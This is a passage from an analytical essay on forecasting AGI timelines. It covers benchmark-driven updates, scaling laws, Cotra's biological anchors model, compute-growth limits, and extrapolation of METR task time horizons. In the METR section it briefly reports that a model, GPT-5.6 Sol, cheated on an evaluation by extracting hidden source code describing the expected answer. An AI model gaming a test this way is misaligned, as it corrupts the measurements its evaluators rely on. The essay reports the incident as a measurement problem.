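With the first column fixed at 60%, the result runs from 20% to 75% depending on how surprising the jump would be if AGI is far off. The history of the field suggests that it would not be very surprising, since AGI did not soon follow the successes in chess and Go. Scores on a new test also often rise quickly once researchers start working on it. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of language models, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The 2021–2023 jump was unusual because the same general-purpose models improved in mathematics, law, programming and dozens of school subjects at once. This breadth is the best reason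 to keep the second column low, though no data set shows whether 15% or 30% is right.

Forecasters seem to have used modest ratios. Cotra calculated that her move from 15% to 35% implied a ratio of about 3 for everything she had learned or reconsidered in two years. Lifland went from slightly more than 10% by 2036 to about 20%, which implies a ratio of at most 2.25.

A forecaster should also apply the ratio once to all the tests together. Multiplying by 4 for each of MATH, MMLU, HumanEval and the bar exam would give a combined ratio of 256 and raise a 20% probability to over 98%. This would overcount the evidence, because larger models with better training do better on all of these tests. Once a forecaster knows that general language models have improved greatly, each additional exam adds little evidence.

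### Did scaling laws make the jump predictable?

By 2020, researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's performance to the resources used to train it. One objection to shortening timelines because of the jumps is that the improvement followed these laws, which don't predict when AGI will arrive.

OpenAI tested this with GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the formula

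L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. They fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very accurate.

However, nobody could have predicted from L(C) that a model would pass the bar exam, because L(C) gives only the model's loss. OpenAI did predict how often GPT-4 would solve some HumanEval problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But the method worked only for problems that the smaller models could already solve at least sometimes, and it excluded the 15 hardest. OpenAI also reports a reasoning task on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The objection therefore explains why models kept improving, but not which abilities they would gain. A forecaster who trusted the scaling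 laws in 2021 should have expected lower loss under both short and long timelines, and so should have learned mainly from the abilities that came with it.

Researchers also dispute whether these abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It called such abilities "emergent" because extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of the sudden changes came from all-or-nothing scoring.

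Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and a single error ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time solves 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, of such problems. At 93% per step, it solves 48%. Steady improvement on single steps therefore shows up as a jump in the final score, similar in size to the one on MATH.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, finer measurements could give forecasters some warning of the next jump. The jumps still matter because users care about whole answers, but forecasters probably shouldn't treat a jump in the score as a jump in the underlying ability. Applying this to AGI is difficult because nobody knows how reliable the individual steps must be before AI can do an entire job.

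### Are tests evidence about useful work?

Martínez gives several reasons why passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can work as a lawyer. The exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Training on a large part of the internet also in effect gives a model an open book in a closed-book exam. OpenAI scored GPT-4 with and without the questions it had seen during training and reported the lower score, but this doesn't address the more general advantage of having read so much.

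This objection was strong at the time. By 2022, language models had seen less commercial use than Cotra had expected, and she counted this as a reason for later dates. In the example, if a model can pass exams without being close to doing the corresponding jobs, high scores are quite likely under "long" as well. Raising that likelihood from 15% to 30% lowers the final probability of "short" from 50% to 33%.

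The test scores of 2022 were an early sign of practical ability in software. ChatGPT appeared a few months after Cotra's revision, and by 2026 AI could often complete very large programming tasks when the results were easy to check, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes. The scores may be a weaker guide to much professional work, because its results are harder to check than exam answers.

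### Were the gains a one-off?

Companies greatly increased their spending on training in these years, and they cannot keep multiplying it indefinitely. If that spending explains the jump in capabilities, forecasters should not expect another jump of the same size for the same effort. Critics of Cotra's revision argued that the record scores on MATH and MMLU came from fairly simple techniques and huge amounts of computation.

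The breakdown of Minerva's score suggests that spending alone doesn't explain the gains. The score rose from 8.8% to 50.3% with no change in model size. The extra training and solving each problem 64 times did require more computation, but a much smaller model given the same treatment also passed 40%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reaches a similar conclusion about the following years. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation fairly well, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

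The best MATH score rose by another 19 points in the next year and reached almost 95% by the start of 2025, as researchers kept finding improvements. This makes it less convincing to object that new methods are also one-off gains, since researchers can introduce majority voting only once. The spending objection is stronger for the tail of the distribution, which is long partly because growth in computing power will probably slow.

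### Should people have updated earlier?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed in 2023 that many people, himself included, became much more worried about AI each time a new model came out, even though they had expected it to be better than the last. He argued that if people can foresee what they will think after seeing a better model, they should take that into account now. He was writing about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but the reasoning applies equally to timelines.

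In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. A person who says 10% today because the future model doesn't yet feel real is being inconsistent.

Carlsmith allows that the direction of an update can be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election will probably become surer when they open the newspaper, but a 1% chance of a much larger drop in confidence balances this likely small increase. Because of this balance, nobody should assign more than a 1/x chance to their probability of something growing x-fold.

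The forecaster in the worked example passes this test. The overall probability of the jump was 12% + 12% = 24%. If it had not come, the probability of "short" would have fallen to 0.08/0.76, or 10.5%. The weighted average of the two outcomes, 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5%, is the original 20%. A forecaster who was already 80% sure in 2021 that language models would improve this much could have gone from 20% to at most 25%, since 20%/0.8 = 25%. If they moved to 50%, either their original 20% was too low or they overreacted later.

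Kokotajlo's forecasts fit this pattern well. He had already shortened his timeline drastically in 2020, and the results of the next two years were roughly what he expected, so they moved it only slightly. A large change was reasonable for forecasters who had expected 12.7% on MATH. GPT-4's release, however, gave Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters little reason to change their timelines again, because they had predicted its scores fairly well by July 2022. Carlsmith allows that seeing a model first hand can reveal something that abstract forecasts miss. Even so, many people in 2023 were probably catching up with evidence that had been public for a year or more.

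### When the jump does not come

Forecasters who would shorten their timelines after a jump in capability should lengthen them if the jump doesn't come. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applied this rule in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5. At the start of that year he had thought that companies might achieve very fast progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. He had considered it plausible that by August AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, but it did not reach that level.

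Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. These revisions imply likelihood ratios of 0.53 and 0.82. In the worked example, the absence of a jump has a ratio of 40/85, or 0.47, so the 2029 revision is about the size the rule would give.

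Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the long-term average, but Greenblatt's timeline still became longer because he had given real weight to even faster progress. His estimate for 2029 changed more than his estimate for 2033 because the earlier date depended on an exceptional year. He thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he gave that milestone about a 25% chance. He expected automated research engineering to take more than a year after that, and the rest of AI research probably several more months. Steady progress partly supported the 2033 date, since it made the trend less likely to level off soon.

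A reader objected that Greenblatt might be reading too much into one model. OpenAI could have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, and might have had stronger unreleased models. This is a fair reason to update less, though Greenblatt was relying on eight months of results from several companies. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt and moved his own median to the end of 2029.

The evidence soon pointed towards faster progress. Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but Redwood Research reports that he came to expect it to be considerably faster, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. His August revision may still have been reasonable given the evidence available then. Other forecasters had to correct themselves even sooner. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's mid-January predictions for the whole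 year. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks that AI can complete was already clearly too cautious.

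## Forecasts from computing power

Forecasters can't tell from a test score how much further AI has to go, so some estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when a developer could afford it. The most influential model of this kind is "biological anchors", which Cotra built for Open Philanthropy. When she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". Staff at Epoch AI later rated five forecasting models for trustworthiness and gave hers half of the total weight.

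Cotra measured computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and had some reason to treat it as the main constraint. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, many successful algorithms had existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them work well. Computation also grew far more than algorithms improved. It increased about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022, while algorithms for a standard image-recognition task became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2019.

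### From the brain to a requirement

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She had in mind a single trained model, run in many copies. Since nobody had built one, she based several estimates on the human brain, which she took as proof that general intelligence is possible.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
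|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
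| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are too low | higher | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, the raw comparison suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised this figure and gave the anchor little weight, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Such a low requirement also implied a substantial chance that a system the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing *StarCraft*, would already be transformative. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search that eventually found the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

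Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. In these, a transformative model does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, so the computation needed to train it depends on how much experience it needs. Larger models need more training examples, and each example lasts one "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but it could take a year to learn whether a business strategy works. Cotra had no way to measure the horizon for transformative AI, so she considered everything from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. She called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecasting model.

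The genome anchor combines fewer parameters with long horizons, because evolution involves only sparse feedback about how good a genome is.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. After rising rapidly until 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

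These trends combine into growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. While all three continue, it grows about 2.5-fold a year. The wait for any given requirement is then

years = log₁₀(requirement / largest affordable run) / log₁₀(annual growth factor)

At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, each factor of ten takes about two and a half years, so uncertainty over many orders of magnitude becomes uncertainty over decades. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is about 33 years of growth. Epoch AI puts the full range, from the low end of the lifetime anchor to the high end of the evolution anchor, at 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP, or about 70 years of growth.

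The later orders of magnitude take longer still. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach Cotra's ceiling in the early 2040s. Effective compute would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year, so each factor of ten would take about four years. The price of computation would stop falling after about fifty years, which would slow growth again.

Combining the requirement with these projections gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 2031, the median is 2052 and the 90th percentile is after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. These figures imply an average hazard rate of 2.7% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 1.7% a year between 2050 and 2100.

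Cotra's August 2022 revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

### Does the brain tell us anything about the date?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a series of imagined conversations, starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow as he had expected.

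Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph for the second and know almost nothing about the third. The brain provides one data point about how much computation evolution needed, with methods very unlike ours.

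Yudkowsky compares forecasting AGI from the brain's computation with forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is clearly absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the forecast from computation seems plausible only because we understand this difference less well.

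Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was better at setting a "soft upper bound" on the wait for transformative AI than at identifying a date. He reasoned that once developers could afford an extremely wasteful method of building it, and had had decades to improve on that method, they would probably have succeeded. He also saw more reason to expect programmers to match the brain's computational efficiency than to expect engineers to match its energy efficiency.

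Karnofsky's reply preserves part of the model but weakens its headline result. An upper bound can rule out very long waits, but it can't show that 2052 is a better median than 2035. The bound is also uncertain because computation may not be enough. Karnofsky thought the lack of suitable training data and environments was a stronger objection than Yudkowsky's. A reader of Cotra's draft answered that the framework can handle this objection, since anyone worried about data can put more probability on high requirements and assume that they fall more slowly. That is true, but if forecasters can choose any requirement, they can also get almost any date from the framework.

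A later criticism supports Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. To convert from brains to machines, Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this number on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a computer chip's energy efficiency with the brain's. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But by Cotra's own assumptions, two decades of better algorithms should reduce the computing requirement about 250-fold, so her estimate contained little information about the 2020 algorithms it was supposed to describe.

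### Which inputs proved wrong

The model's largest known error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this than on any other main component. She relied mainly on the image-recognition study, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that doesn't exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where there is more left to improve. Cotra and Davidson also did not account for companies running their largest training jobs for longer.

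Epoch AI estimates that in the years to 2025, physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson had expected a combined 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions for later years imply a lower rate of 2.5-fold, perhaps because she expected especially fast growth before 2025.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

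| Annual growth in effective compute | Time per factor of ten | Date when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold | 1 year | 2031 |

If the requirement stays the same, faster growth alone moves the date 17 years earlier. Cotra's published curve gave less than a 10% chance of such an early arrival, partly because she used single values for some of these trends. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this in 2022, arguing that she should have used probability distributions for the price trend and algorithmic progress, which would have widened the forecast.

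In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. His version predicted full automation of the economy around 2030, instead of 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth figures and concludes that one or two wrong parameters had spoiled an otherwise excellent model. However, in Crox's calculation the growth figures alone moved the date only to late 2034. He also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, an input he found hard to ground in data. This assumption lowered the requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. So part of the revision came from a new guess about the requirement, which Yudkowsky said nobody could estimate.

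The corrected model's agreement with current opinion is also weak evidence that the model is right, because AGI has not arrived and many forecasters used the same growth figures. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s.

Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median. But the tails do depend on the extreme anchors. According to Karnofsky, the evolution anchor gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, so it contributed about 5 points to the 22% chance of a later arrival. If the 10% reserved for even higher requirements also falls after 2100, these two assumptions account for 15 of the 22 points. Someone who finds the nematode calculation meaningless should therefore give little weight to Cotra's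 probabilities for dates after 2100, even if they accept her median.

### Why growth in computation cannot continue at this rate

Much of the recent growth in computation has come from spending, which rose about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 billion in five years and $1 trillion in seven and a half. It would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, about $300 billion for the United States, in six years. Crox expected that by around 2030 a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and roughly as much again to serve its customers. He thought a company was unlikely to spend that much unless AGI already seemed very close.

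Electricity sets another limit. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, demand for power grows about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt training site would need a hundred gigawatts in under five years, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. Chip production is also a constraint. AI companies can buy a growing share of the world's advanced chips for a while, but once they are buying most of them, their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories.

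These limits don't give an exact date for the slowdown, and past estimates of computing growth have been unreliable. Epoch AI found that an influential OpenAI analysis had overestimated growth, and that the trend it described was probably already breaking down when OpenAI published it. But spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Once spending stops rising as a share of the economy, growth in computation will come mainly from cheaper hardware, which has recently improved by 35% to 60% a year.

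### How a slowdown produces a near peak and a long tail

If AI progress depends on effective compute, the hazard rate, or the chance of reaching AGI in a given year if it hasn't arrived already, depends on how quickly developers move through the range of possible compute requirements. When growth slows from an order of magnitude every year to one every several years, the hazard rate falls.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks that AGI needs somewhere between 0 and 15 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every point in that range equally likely. Effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2031. That covers five of the 15 orders of magnitude, so there is a one-in-three chance of AGI by then. The hazard rate rises from 6.7% in 2027 to 9.1% in 2031, because each year without AGI leaves fewer possibilities. What happens next depends on the slowdown:

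| Growth in effective compute after 2031 | Hazard rate in 2032 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (no slowdown) | 10% | mid-2028 | mid-2034 | mid-2040 |
| Fourfold a year | 6% | mid-2028 | early 2036 | early 2046 |
| Twofold a year | 3% | mid-2028 | early 2040 | early 2060 |

The fourfold case is roughly what would happen if physical computation slowed but algorithms kept improving threefold a year. In the twofold case, algorithmic progress also slows, which is plausible because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Crox also assumed that algorithmic progress would slow, though only half as much as growth in computation.

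In the most severe case, the slowdown leaves the 10th percentile unchanged but delays the median by about six years and the 90th percentile by about twenty. A forecaster can therefore expect a slowdown and still assign a high probability to AGI arriving in the next few years. Much of the long tail comes from the possibility that AGI requires slightly more computing power than developers can reach before growth slows.

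A year without AGI also changes the forecast more when computing power is growing quickly. In the twofold case, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, ten orders of magnitude remain possible for the computing power required, and the median moves from early 2040 to late 2048. It moves because the forecaster has learned that the requirement was not in the range that developers could cross quickly.

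The same arithmetic applies to the last stage before AGI. In his successor to Cotra's model, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson estimates that going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take about four years if it grew tenfold each year, but 13 years if it doubled each year.

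Cotra's 2022 probabilities have a similar shape. They imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6% from 2036 to 2040, and 2% during the 2040s. She chose these round probabilities by judgement, so the exact rates mean little, but the fall after 2040 is what one would expect from someone who thinks rapid growth in computation will end.

### Could better algorithms replace the lost growth?

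This explanation of the tail fails if something else speeds up when growth in computation slows. If growth in physical computation in the example fell from 3.6-fold to 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 7.6-fold a year instead of threefold to keep total growth at 10.7-fold. Because yearly gains multiply, this would require about 1.9 years of normal algorithmic progress each year. AI that nearly doubled the pace of algorithmic research would therefore keep total growth from slowing, if researchers still had enough computing power for experiments.

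Davidson's model includes this effect. As AI takes over more tasks, it attracts investment and speeds up research, so the median time from 20% to 100% automation is only three years. In Crox's updated version, effective compute increases by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. But most of that increase comes when AI can already do nearly all the work, so it is more relevant to the time from AGI to superintelligence than to the time to AGI. The tail depends on whether partial automation speeds up research enough before money, power or chips run short.

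Algorithms may also be unable to improve quickly without more computation. Many earlier ideas became useful only once researchers could test them at a larger scale. If the same is true of new ideas, a shortage of computing power would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

A forecaster who can't decide between these possibilities can mix them. Giving equal weight to the tenfold and twofold cases produces a median of late 2035 and a 90th percentile of 2055. Compared with no slowdown, the median is less than two years later, but the 90th percentile is 15 years later.

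## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much AGI needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides a more direct measure of progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the system fails half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to tasks that would take a person months or years.

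### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, eight hours long, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scored every attempt.

Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

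Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to this decline:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is 0.86, and the system completes 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

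*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI's 80% time horizon is about two doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. At the original rate of progress, AI would need another 14 months to do with 80% reliability what it could already do half the time.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake it for the time an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI succeeds at a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% chance of success at the horizon is an average, and the chance varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

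### From seven months to four

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. Progress since 2024 seemed faster, but they had only seven leading models from that period.

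METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and found a faster recent trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old measurements for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every three to four and a half months, depending on the starting year. Some of the speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new task suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line between them steeper.

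New models soon supported the faster trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she called this too cautious after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the tasks became too easy

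The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Only 31 of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had human completion times for just five of those. If a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

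Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached this limit. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, and METR has far more tasks of that length. When METR added the result to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

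The critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that METR's chart hides very wide intervals and that the suite has too few long tasks. In a reply, METR accepted the point about long tasks but defended comparisons between models, because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all the models share.

Cheating made measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) reported that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

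In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented results from an updated suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, so Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year was about right.

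### From a work-day to a work-year

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon and counts the doublings that remain:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, or seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, AI would reach tasks of that length in July 2028 if the length doubles every four months (28 months in total), or in April 2030 if it doubles every seven months (49 months in total). Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, also gives the middle of 2028.

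With a four-month doubling time, the wide interval for Mythos Preview changes the forecast by only 11 months. Reaching a work-year would take 32 months starting from 8.5 hours and 21 months starting from 55 hours. Requiring 80% reliability lengthens the wait. The starting point is then 3 hours 6 minutes, more than nine doublings short of a work-year, which would take 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower.

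The choice of target is much less certain. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful. Their central estimate for when AI would reach it was mid-2029. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to a work-year, but calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products. Kokotajlo has asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough to automate coding, or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed.

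The doubling time may also change. The table shows how many months it would take to reach longer horizons, starting from 16 hours. In the "speeding up" column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. In the "slowing down" column, each later one takes 20% more time than the one before.

| Target at 50% success | Doublings | Speeding up | Constant 4 months | Constant 7 months | Slowing down |
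|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.4 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 17 |
| One work-year | 7.0 | 21 | 28 | 49 | 51 |
| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 26 | 41 | 72 | 111 |
| 100 work-years | 13.6 | 30 | 54 | 95 | 219 |

If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the median wait is about three years, the mean is four and a half, and the longest is 18. The longest waits combine a distant target with slowing progress. The target changes the wait by almost 17 years in the "slowing down" column but hardly matters in the "speeding up" column, where the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months) add up to only 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

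Even this table assumes that some finite horizon on software tasks is enough. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) notes that even the slower trend leads to month-long tasks by the end of the decade. It gives a median of the end of 2028 for automated AI research, and a median one year later for AI that is better than people at more than 95% of current intellectual work. The trend directly supports the claim about month-long tasks, but the other two forecasts also require a judgement about what such an AI could do.

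### Are benchmark hours the same as working hours?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on problems from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI systems performed as the contractors' times would predict. A one-day horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer can do in a day than to what an experienced employee can.

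If real work is always harder by the same factor, the forecast moves later by a fixed amount. A tenfold shorter horizon is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 13 months at the four-month rate. Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap when they scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

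Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is larger and growing. He compares projected METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research tasks. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October, which would lengthen the delay each year.

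His comparison has weaknesses. He estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. Four months is also a short time to measure a trend. Still, the comparison is a serious reason to doubt that a benchmark's doubling time applies directly to research jobs.

The November results also suggest that AI is weaker when success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because AI research involves such judgements, AI could reach a long time horizon on checkable tasks well before it can do all the work of AI research.

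A single time horizon also doesn't show how success varies with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, describes the full success curve as a more complete summary. Two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different success rates on short tasks, where an employer may need 99% reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

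### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A faster recent trend could be a one-time speedup or the start of continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which for METR's data means a constant doubling time. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a second for earlier models. A third used a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five curved upwards in different ways, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

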